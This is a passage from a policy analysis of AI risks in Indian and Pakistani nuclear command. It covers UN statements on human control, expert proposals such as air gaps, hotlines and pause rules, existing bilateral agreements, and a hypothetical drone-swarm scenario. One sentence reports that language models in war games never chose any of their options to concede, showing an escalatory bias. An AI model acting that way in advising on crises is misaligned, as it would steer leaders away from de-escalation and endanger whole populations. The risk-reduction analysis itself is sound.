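Still, a government that wants wide limits can vote for narrow ones as a first step, as Egypt did. Its delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and said that AI creates risks throughout the life of a nuclear weapon. Egypt has no nuclear weapons, so the request to publish policies on NC3 would not affect it. This suggests that the request mattered more to Pakistan's vote than the narrow scope did, although Pakistan may simply not have wanted to accept a rule that India had declined.

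### What each government says for itself

Both governments returned to the subject in 2026. On 19 October, India's speaker, Manish Tewari, told the First Committee that India accepts "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as quoted in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The headline goes further than the sentences the article quotes from Tewari, which do not use the phrase "human in the loop" or mention warning or advice.

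India's wording has changed slightly since 2025, when it said that humans "would" decide, which sounds like a description of its own practice. It now says that they "should", which is a principle for everyone. The change could be a step towards an international rule, or it could simply reflect a different speechwriter. Nothing in Tewari's speech suggests that India would now vote for the broader text of 2025.

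On 24 September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council, where Pakistan was an elected member, that applications of AI "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited". He also called AI-driven command and control a grave danger, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025) reports that he wanted the UN Charter and international law to govern military AI in full.

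This is much wider than India's sentence, because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But it is a demand addressed to all states, and Asif did not describe how Pakistan controls AI in its own forces. He was clearly referring to India when he complained that a nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and dual-capable cruise missiles against another in May 2025.

Pakistan came closer to India's wording on 24 November 2026, when it told the Security Council that decisions on nuclear use must remain under human control, according to A News. The two governments now say almost the same thing on this point, but they have not said it in a joint text.

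The entries below show how the narrow and broad wordings differ in practice when applied to particular systems. They are plain readings of short texts, and a government's lawyers could dispute several of them.

| What the software does | Decision only (India; Pakistan in November 2026; Biden–Xi) | US–British–French statement | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to launch by itself | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
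| Launches after an alarm, under a rule that leaders approved in peacetime | Unclear | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Reports a missile attack to leaders, with no officer checking | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Ranks the options that leaders see | Allowed | Allowed if people stay involved | Allowed under human oversight |
| Predicts when a missile part will fail | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed under human oversight |

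The second row is the most worrying for South Asia. Mian and his colleagues warned that any response within the region's short warning times would have to be automatic. A government that approved such a response in peacetime could claim that humans had made the decision, even though nobody decided anything when the response was triggered. There is no sign that India or Pakistan has done this, and India's rule that only its Political Council may authorise nuclear use suggests that India has not. But the sentence that both governments now repeat would not clearly forbid it.

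Software that sends warnings straight to leaders, as in the third row, is a more likely development, and that sentence would allow it.

### Would an invitation have helped?

The simplest explanation for the absence of India and Pakistan is that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states talk among themselves. This explains the 2022 statement well, because the three governments wrote it for an NPT conference, and India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty.

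Neither India nor Pakistan would have accepted a pledge tied to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In October 2025 Pakistan told the UN First Committee that the NPT is "inherently unequal and discriminatory" and that the conclusions of its review conferences do not bind Pakistan. India said there is no question of its joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which is the only status the treaty could give it. India (2025) added in a written statement that, under the law of treaties, a state is bound only by what it has freely accepted.

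India and Pakistan vote together on this subject. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records that they cast the committee's only votes against one paragraph of a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament, while 151 states voted for it. Pakistan had objected that the paragraph was among those that repeated "ritualistic" calls about the NPT and nuclear material.

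Resolution 80/23 has a little of the same problem, because it assigns some of the follow-up work to meetings of parties to relevant treaties. But neither India's explanation nor the RSIS summary of Pakistan's lists this as an objection, so it probably did not decide their votes.

Russia's delegate said such talks should take place mainly among states that possess nuclear weapons, which would include India and Pakistan. That would suit both countries better than talks among the five, but Russia used the idea as an argument for voting no and did not propose a date or place.

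India and Pakistan did not sign the 2022 statement because they were excluded from it, but exclusion does not explain why neither has issued a similar one. A government can publish a policy without an invitation. India has already stated its principle unilaterally, and it could add a sentence on warning systems at any time.

#### India's own proposals

India also complains, with some justice, that others ignore its proposals. Since 1998 it has put forward a resolution, "Reducing Nuclear Danger", that calls on states to take nuclear weapons off high alert so that they can't be fired quickly by mistake. In 2025 the Assembly adopted it by 117 votes to 50, with 11 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France had requested the vote.

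This proposal is arguably more useful against false alarms than a promise about AI. A government that can't fire for several hours can't start a nuclear war over a bad radar reading, whatever software produced it. India's position would be stronger if India clearly followed its own advice, but reports about its own readiness put that in doubt.

India has a similar proposal about first use. In October 2026, it told the committee that it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment, according to News India Times. Pakistan has no reason to accept, because its policy depends on the threat of first use. So either country may refuse to join an agreement, depending on who wrote it.

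### Secrecy

Every nuclear-armed state hides how its nuclear command, control and communications systems work, partly because an enemy who knows which links carry launch orders knows what to attack. Pakistan has a particular reason to hide where its warheads are and how it would disperse them.

The resolution called for much less than this. A government could publish one page stating that people check every warning before it reaches the prime minister, without revealing where its radars are. The text also protects national security and makes reports on implementation voluntary.

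A government might still object to the second paragraph for reasons of secrecy, because other states could ask awkward questions about a published policy. An official who says that people check every warning may have to explain how many people do so and how long they have. If the answer were one officer and ten seconds, the government would be more comfortable saying nothing about its policy.

If the request to publish policies had been the only obstacle, India and Pakistan could have opposed that paragraph of the AI resolution and supported the first, which demands human control. Separate votes on paragraphs were possible, since Switzerland abstained on one and voted for the whole resolution. Both India and Pakistan know how to object to part of a resolution. In the same session, Pakistan supported a resolution on the Middle East but voted against two of its paragraphs.

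### Regional arms control

Many accounts of why South Asia has so few arms-control agreements begin with India's refusal to accept regional ones. India confirmed this refusal in November 2026, when it voted against a resolution sponsored by Pakistan and Belarus on controlling conventional weapons at the regional level. The First Committee approved the resolution by 180 votes to 2, with Israel casting the other vote against.

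Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?* gives India's reasons. The Indian diplomat Anmol Sher Bedi said that security concerns extend beyond narrowly defined regions and that preserving a balance within such a region "appears unrealistic". He also pointed out that a UN commission had already agreed three sets of guidelines on the subject, in 1993, 1999 and 2017.

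India's main concern is that the resolution gives a "special responsibility" to states with larger forces. In South Asia that means India, which won't accept limits that leave out China. India also voted against a paragraph that referred to proposals for South Asia.

India is less isolated than the total suggests. A Press Trust of India report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala quotes people familiar with the matter as saying that the United States voted against the main operative paragraph and that about 50 states abstained on it, including Russia and most EU members. They also said India had taken the same position for almost three decades. AI is therefore not the cause of India's opposition.

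India's argument that arms control is a global matter explains why it would resist a regional limit on AI-enabled surveillance, but not why it abstained on resolution 80/23, which was a global text. By that argument, India should find a global rule on human control easier to accept than a regional one.

India does accept some regional measures. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on confidence-building measures in the regional context without a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will, so India did not force one. Pakistan had spoken in favour of the resolution. India also has working agreements with Pakistan on missile tests, nuclear sites and nuclear accidents. India objects to a balance of forces with Pakistan, but a joint declaration that humans will decide on nuclear use would not require one.

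### Autonomous weapons

India and Pakistan disagree most openly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Pakistan has called for a ban before such weapons spread, describing them as illegal, inhumane and destabilising. It also fears that terrorists would get them.

India opposes a binding ban on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it was one of a handful of states that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on them. It prefers to leave the matter to expert talks in Geneva, where decisions need consensus, so every participant, including India, has a veto.

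This disagreement probably helps explain why both countries are missing from the US-led Political Declaration. The declaration is based on the assumption that armies will use autonomous weapons, and it sets out how to do so responsibly. India and Pakistan could therefore have stayed out for opposite reasons, since a government that wants a ban can see the declaration as permission, while one that wants a free hand may see it as the beginning of outside rules.

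It explains much less about nuclear command, because a country can want autonomous drones and still insist that its prime minister decide on nuclear use, as India roughly does.

India and Pakistan also act more alike than their speeches suggest. Both sent drones across the border in May 2025, and Pakistan's army has since signed a memorandum with Powerus on autonomous systems. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pakistan's policy, because Asif asked for a ban only on uses without "meaningful" human control, and Pakistan could argue that its own drones are under such control. That argument depends on an undefined concept, the same one India cited as a reason for abstaining on the nuclear resolution.

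## What do the experts recommend, and would it work?

Khan argues that India and Pakistan can reduce the dangers of AI without a sweeping arms control treaty. Such a treaty would be hard to reach, since India rejects regional limits and Pakistan distrusts narrow global ones. Khan proposes three measures, and Sethi proposes seven. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) has a longer list for all nuclear-armed states, and Topychkanov's 2020 volume has several proposals specifically for South Asia.

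Many of these recommendations overlap. They differ mainly in what a government would have to change: its public promises, the equipment inside its nuclear command, its weapons, or how its forces behave near the border.

### Public promises

Khan's first recommendation is that both governments publicly reaffirm that they will keep nuclear launch under meaningful human control and not delegate it to autonomous systems. Sethi would ideally have the promise cover decision support and communications too. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, proposes that all nuclear-armed states make the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024. If a joint statement proves too difficult, she would accept separate ones.

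India and Pakistan have more or less done this already, so they would give up little by agreeing to a joint text. It would also achieve little, because a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself is probably the least likely AI danger in the region, and nobody could check the promise without inspecting each country's command system. Khan defends declarations on the grounds that they clarify red lines, but they do so only if governments explain where those lines are.

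Su and colleagues report that some experts think such promises give "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules come with them. They also report that some officials from countries without nuclear weapons privately worry that the promises make it look acceptable for humans to use the weapons.

India would probably object to a version that covers warning and advice, as it did at the UN. Pakistan might find it easier to accept because, according to Su and colleagues, it signed the Seoul Blueprint, which uses the broad wording.

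A better promise would define human control. Yanitra Kumaraguru, the Sri Lankan law lecturer in Topychkanov's volume, defines it for autonomous weapons. Under her definition, the operator must understand the situation, have the necessary information and enough time, and be able to step in immediately before the weapon uses force. Approving a machine's suggestion without understanding the context doesn't count as human control.

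Her definition would be very demanding if governments applied it to nuclear warning in South Asia. If a missile flew the flattened path that Mian and his colleagues modelled, Indian leaders would have about 100 seconds to decide, which is hard to call enough. A government that accepted the definition would have to give up launch on warning, with or without AI. India could do that more easily than Pakistan because it has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first.

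### Changes inside nuclear command

Sethi first recommends an air gap between the launch command and the systems for warning and decision support, with no cable or radio link joining them. An officer would have to read a warning on one machine and enter an order on another, so a software error or a hacker in the warning network could not send an order directly.

The gap is among the best ideas on the list because it blocks the worst outcome and adds only a few seconds' delay. It would not stop bad information, because an officer who believes a false alarm will carry it across by hand. Hackers could also get past it, as the Stuxnet computer worm did when it reached Iranian enrichment machinery that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. India and Pakistan may each have a gap already, but neither could prove it without letting the other inspect its most secret network.

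Her second measure is to use AI only for decision support, and possibly to forbid it to generate policy options. Software could report that four launchers had left a garrison, but only staff officers could propose what to do about it. This addresses automation bias, since a leader with two minutes to decide will probably choose from whatever list is on the screen. In Kenneth Payne's war games, language models had eight ways to concede and never chose any of them, so a list written by a similar model might leave out backing down.

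Information is hard to separate from options. A map that highlights three Pakistani bases in red, for example, is already close to a recommendation. A workable rule might be that officers write the options in peacetime, and software may update the flight times but may not add, remove or reorder options. Officers who want more help from AI could reasonably object that options written in advance may not fit the crisis at hand.

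Sethi also wants people to have more room to intervene at every stage and slow the process down. Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear systems. They compare it to large technology companies' 2024 commitment, which people have described as a kill switch for models whose risks prove intolerable. Switching off a faulty warning program is safe only if crews can do the job without it. They would need an older display to fall back on and regular practice with it, which costs money every year and is easy to cut from a budget.

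India and Pakistan could take some useful steps without announcing them. Su and colleagues point to the American review of 2022, which looked for ways nuclear systems could fail, and want any such review to include failures of AI models. Each country could conduct one in secret. Both could also set stricter testing standards for software suppliers, which India's defence ministry could write into contracts with firms such as Sarvam.

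### Limits on weapons

Sethi would ban the use of autonomous weapons to deliver nuclear warheads. The danger is that such a weapon could choose the wrong target or get lost when nobody can call it back. Su and colleagues consider an international ban a realistic early goal because experts think no such weapon is in service yet. Russia is reportedly developing one, a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon.

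No public evidence suggests that India or Pakistan wants nuclear drones, so both could probably accept a ban on those alone. But Su and colleagues add that the ban might have to cover every dual-capable platform, because otherwise a government could evade it by calling its nuclear drone conventional. A ban that broad would raise the dispute over whether the BrahMos is dual-capable.

A ban would also need to define "autonomous". Every cruise missile steers itself after launch, so the ban would presumably allow missiles to steer themselves but not to choose their targets. An inspector looking at a missile from outside couldn't tell whether it can choose a target, and a software update could add or remove that ability.

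Kumaraguru goes much further and wants a treaty against developing, producing or using any lethal autonomous weapon, before such weapons spread. She cites as precedent a 1995 agreement that banned blinding lasers in advance. She would move the talks out of the UN forum in Geneva if its consensus rule kept blocking them.

Topychkanov doubts that this will happen. He notes that nuclear arms control has never restricted a technology during research, and that governments usually act after testing or use has shown them what they could limit. He also thinks that neither India nor Pakistan finds a ban on development and production attractive. That is surprising for Pakistan, whose diplomats have called for a ban for years. Both could be true if Pakistan likes the idea mainly because of what India would have to give up.

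Topychkanov suggests that states could make compliance easier to check by announcing deployments of autonomous weapons in advance and keeping the weapons at agreed locations. Satellites could then help show whether India's drone launchers were where India had promised to keep them, but not whether the drones were autonomous.

### Rules for ships, drones and networks

Rules about behaviour are easier to check than rules about software, because the other side sees what happens. Most authors cite as their model the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. It was mainly meant to stop the two navies' ships from colliding, and a captain can see whether the other ship keeps its distance.

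Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan researcher in Topychkanov's volume, recommends a similar agreement for South Asia. Topychkanov would extend it to autonomous weapons at sea. Su and colleagues suggest a 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities as a second model. An Indian underwater drone that strayed too close to a Pakistani submarine would break such an agreement, and the submarine's crew might hear it. Navies that want to practise following each other's submarines would be the most likely to object.

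Meegoda also wants India, Pakistan and China to set up nuclear risk-reduction centres like those in Washington and Moscow. These are permanent offices for exchanging notices and urgent questions, and the American one began handling cyber incidents in 2013. China would probably stay out, so India and Pakistan would have to start without it. India has accepted hotlines with Pakistan that didn't include China before.

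Khan proposes a dedicated channel for the two militaries to quickly establish whose drones had crossed the border and how to de-escalate. She argues that existing hotlines rest on the assumption that people will work out what happened at human speed. Su and colleagues also suggest hotlines for incidents that involve AI, and think they "could be particularly relevant" to India and Pakistan. Sethi's final measure is similar but wider, covering secure and trusted channels for people as well as machines.

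Khan pairs the channel with "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defence. During an ambiguous alert, the crew would need a second confirmation before the system could fire at new kinds of target. After an incident, the two militaries would tell each other which systems had fired, what had fooled them and what they had misidentified. This exchange may be the hardest part to agree on, because an Indian officer who admitted that jamming had sent his drones off course would be telling Pakistan that its jamming works.

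#### Cyber attacks

Khan and Sethi also want to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from hackers. Khan would accept an informal understanding that neither side attacks networks adjacent to NC3. Sethi would ban cyber attacks on NC3 and crisis communication channels, and separately ban AI applications that can maliciously alter NC3 data.

The ban on applications is probably unworkable, because a program that finds flaws in your own network can find them in someone else's. A ban on attacks makes more sense, but it also has problems. Pakistan would have to tell India which networks to avoid, which would give India a list of targets. Intelligence agencies on both sides would object to losing access. The victim of an intrusion also can't easily tell who is responsible.

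A looser promise might still help. Both governments could agree not to interfere with the power supply and telephone lines of the other's top leaders, and neither would have to reveal a secret network. The United States and Russia set up a link for cyber incidents in 2013. A similar line would let Pakistani officers at least ask about an intrusion before assuming the worst.

### The agreements that already exist

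India and Pakistan can build on several existing agreements meant to prevent nuclear accidents and misunderstandings, all written before AI was a concern.

| Agreement | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status after May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking nuclear installations, 1988 | Deliberate damage to nuclear facilities; yearly exchange of their locations | Command posts and launchers; unclear on cyber attacks | Working: lists exchanged on 1 January 2026 |
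| Notice of missile tests, 2005 | Ballistic missiles fired from land or sea at targets on the surface | Cruise missiles, air-defence missiles, drones | Due to renew automatically in October 2025 |
| Nuclear accidents, 2007 | Accidents with nuclear weapons that risk fallout or war | Conventional missiles, drones; unclear on false alarms | Unclear: an announced extension ended in 2022 |
| Hotline between directors of military operations | Urgent military messages | No duty to call about a drone | Working: used for the ceasefire of 10 May 2025 and again on 12 May |
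| Hotline between foreign secretaries, agreed in 2004 | Urgent diplomatic messages | The same | No known use in a crisis up to 2024 |

The 1988 agreement has the best record. *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) confirms that the two governments exchanged lists less than eight months after the fighting. *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (News On AIR, 2026) counts this as the 35th exchange in a row, a practice that has continued through every crisis since 1992. Meegoda warned that even good measures could fail at any moment unless the two countries made progress on their border disputes, but this agreement has lasted without such progress.

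The lists of nuclear facilities that India and Pakistan exchange under their non-attack agreement are of limited use. According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, they cover civilian facilities, and each government has doubted that the other's list is complete. Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) relays a judgement that the lists probably omit sites related to nuclear weapons. The same memo notes that the agreement covers "any action" aimed at destroying or damaging an installation, which could include a cyber attack. India and Pakistan could confirm that interpretation with a one-sentence statement.

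Adding command posts would be much harder. Pakistan's nuclear headquarters is close to Nur Khan air base, and India would not want to put that area off limits. India has also repeatedly proposed extending the agreement to civilian and economic targets, and Pakistan has always refused.

#### Missile tests

The Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012) reproduces the terms of the 2005 agreement. Each government must give at least three days' notice before a five-day period in which it plans a test. The launch site and the missile's entire flight path must be at least 40 km from the border or the Line of Control, and the planned impact area must be at least 70 km away.

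The agreement's gaps were obvious from the start. Dawn reported that on the day the two governments signed it, India tested two air-defence missiles that the agreement did not cover. The Stimson Center memo also faults India for giving no notice of a submarine-launched missile. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the agreement works now, because the notices are confidential. The agreement renews every five years unless either government objects, and neither is known to have ended it in October 2025.

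The memo argues that notice of cruise missile tests would have left Pakistan better prepared for India's accidental launch in 2022, but this is doubtful because India had planned no test and so would have sent no notice. Pakistani officers might have taken the lack of notice as a sign that the missile was an attack.

Wider advance notice would help more with ordinary tests, which warning software could otherwise misclassify as attacks. If India announced a cruise missile test for Tuesday, Pakistani engineers could set their software to account for it. The notices could also cover large drone exercises near the border. They would cost little, and each side could check the other's by radar, although armies like to keep new missiles and drones secret.

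#### Accidents

The 2007 agreement comes closest to covering an AI error. The *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires the two governments to notify each other immediately of any accident "relating to nuclear weapons" that could cause fallout or start a nuclear war. They must also act in ways the other is less likely to misinterpret, and use both hotlines for urgent information.

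It is unclear whether a false alarm counts as an accident under the 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or interference that could risk nuclear war. India and Pakistan could add a similar clause, since their agreement allows amendments. An officer whose software reports five missiles could then ask the other side about them without breaking secrecy rules.

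Unlike the missile agreement, this one doesn't renew automatically. In 2017, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an extension to 2022 (*India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement*). It is unclear whether the two governments extended it again, but the Stimson Center memo still listed it among the working agreements in 2024, which is some evidence that they did.

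#### Hotlines

The military hotline is older than the diplomatic one. Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005) reported that India and Pakistan would upgrade the military line and open the diplomatic one by September of that year. The military line helped end the fighting in May 2025, though it took Pakistan's director of military operations hours to reach his Indian counterpart.

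*How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* recommends keeping both lines open at all times, with voice, video and data, and adding a separate technical channel for missile incidents. It rates these proposals as moderately feasible, notice of tests and exercises as easier to agree on, and notice of actual strikes as unlikely. Faster equipment will not help if nobody picks up, so a drone channel would need duty officers who are allowed to answer without asking their ministers first. India's coast guard and Pakistan's maritime security agency created a small precedent for a single-purpose line in 2005, when they agreed to set one up.

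#### Law or habit?

Meegoda thinks confidence-building measures must be legally binding, because India and Pakistan can avoid carrying out softer promises. Khan wants some of hers to be informal. The record supports Meegoda on routine duties, such as the January lists, but contains little evidence about crises. No court would punish a government for ignoring the accident agreement, and officers answer a phone because they want to, whether or not a binding agreement requires it.

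Either way, officials would have to meet. The most recent official talks on nuclear confidence-building listed in the Stimson Center memo took place in December 2012. Topychkanov, Sial and Stefanovich all recommended a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrine that would also cover AI. Su and colleagues think a new forum for the subject is unrealistic and would instead use existing ones, such as the REAIM summits.

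### A drone swarm near an air base

A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows what Khan's drone channel and pause rule could do. One night during a crisis, jamming blocks the satellite navigation of 40 unarmed Indian survey drones, and they drift into Pakistan. A radar at a Pakistani air base detects them 30 km away. At 150 km/h, they will reach the base in 12 minutes.

The base's software classifies them as armed and wrongly reports that an Indian fighter just across the border is controlling them. A long-range missile battery can reach the fighter, and the software is allowed to fire at anything it identifies as part of an attack.

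| Measures in place | If the drones are lost | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The battery shoots down a fighter over India by mistake, and India may strike back | The battery shoots down the fighter at once |
| Hotline only | The battery fires before the call gets through; the call can only limit the damage | As above |
| Pause only | Guns fire at the drones; officers take two minutes to check on the fighter and may find the error | The fighter gets two extra minutes |
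| Both | India explains, Pakistan checks the explanation, and nobody fires across the border | India denies it, the fighter keeps coming, and the battery fires two minutes late |

The hotline doesn't help here without the pause, because software can fire before people have time to talk. The pause could help on its own, but only if the second check is independent of the first. A camera might show that the drones carry no explosives, while two more minutes with the same radar display would probably add nothing. Human checks can also fail. Messmer notes that American Patriot missile crews shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, even though people were involved in the decisions.

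#### Should Pakistan believe the call?

Suppose Pakistani officers think an attack and an accident are equally likely. India would certainly deny attacking if it was an accident, and would deny it 9 times in 10 if it was an attack. A denial would therefore lower the probability of an attack only from 50 to 47 per cent.

The call is more useful if it includes something Pakistan can check. The Indian officer might promise that the fighter will turn away within a minute. Suppose the fighter would turn away in 95 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of real attacks. Once the radar shows the turn, the probability of an attack falls to about 10 per cent.

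#### The cost of waiting

If the attack is real, the harm from waiting depends on which targets the crew must wait to fire at. Khan's rule applies to new targets, so the guns could keep firing at the drones. The fighter, at 900 km/h, would cover another 30 km in two minutes. That could be enough for it to launch a missile or get out of range, and the base might lose parked aircraft and the people working on them.

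A rule that stopped all firing for two minutes would be more dangerous. Assume that the guns reach 15 km and shoot down five drones a minute.

| Distance at which radar first detects the drones | Drones that get through with no pause | Drones that get through after a two-minute pause |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 10 | 10 |
| 15 km | 10 | 20 |
| 10 km | 20 | 30 |

In the first row, the pause causes no extra hits because the drones are still out of range when it ends. In the other rows, it leads to ten more hits. If a local radar first detected a BrahMos missile 33 seconds before impact, the missile would hit before the pause ended, so any sensible rule would exempt fast objects heading for the base.

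Pakistan can also work out when the narrow rule is worth having. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, m the harm from shooting down the fighter by mistake, and d the extra harm from waiting during a real attack. If the check is always right, waiting is better when (1 − p)m > pd, which is the same as p < m/(m + d). If a mistake would be nine times as harmful as the delay, Pakistan should wait unless it is more than 90 per cent sure. If the check catches only half of the mistakes, that threshold falls to about 82 per cent.

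The case for waiting is therefore strongest early in a crisis, when one downed aircraft could set off a new round of strikes. On a night like 10 May 2025, with missiles already hitting air bases, another lost fighter would change less, and p would be higher. Air-defence commanders would probably object to the rule for this reason, and they would also worry that India could exploit a known pause by hiding a real strike behind confusing drones. Pakistan might therefore announce the rule but keep the length of the pause secret.

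### Why keep a promise that nobody can check?

Most of these promises would be easy to break in secret, and governments break promises when they are frightened. A commander who thinks he is about to lose his launchers can remove a pause rule by changing a setting. His opponent knows this, so the promise does little to reassure him in a crisis. Sethi admits that outsiders can't verify human control, and the Stimson Center memo finds that the existing India–Pakistan agreements are all easy to reverse.

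This objection is right about promises that help a country only if its rival keeps them too. If Pakistan leaves Indian networks alone, India benefits, but Pakistan gains only if India does the same. Restraint on cyber attacks is therefore likely to fail early in a war. Limits on autonomous weapons have a similar weakness, because each side fears being the only one to obey them.

It is much weaker against measures that protect the country adopting them. Sethi argues that her steps would reduce risk even if only one government took them, as long as it was fairly open about them. If a Pakistani battery doesn't shoot down an Indian fighter by mistake, Pakistan avoids fighting it didn't want, whatever rules India follows. An air gap protects India from its own faulty software even if Pakistan doesn't know about it.

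Suppose each country has a 2 per cent chance of making a dangerous error in a crisis, independently of the other. The chance of at least one error is then just under 4 per cent. If India halves its own risk, the total falls to about 3 per cent, a reduction of roughly a quarter that requires nothing from Pakistan.

A government could still drop such measures under pressure, particularly if it planned to launch on warning and needed the seconds they take up. It is less likely to drop measures that take a long time to undo. An officer can switch off a pause rule in a moment, but if engineers needed a week to connect the warning computers to the launch system, the air gap between them would have lasted through all four days of fighting in May 2025.
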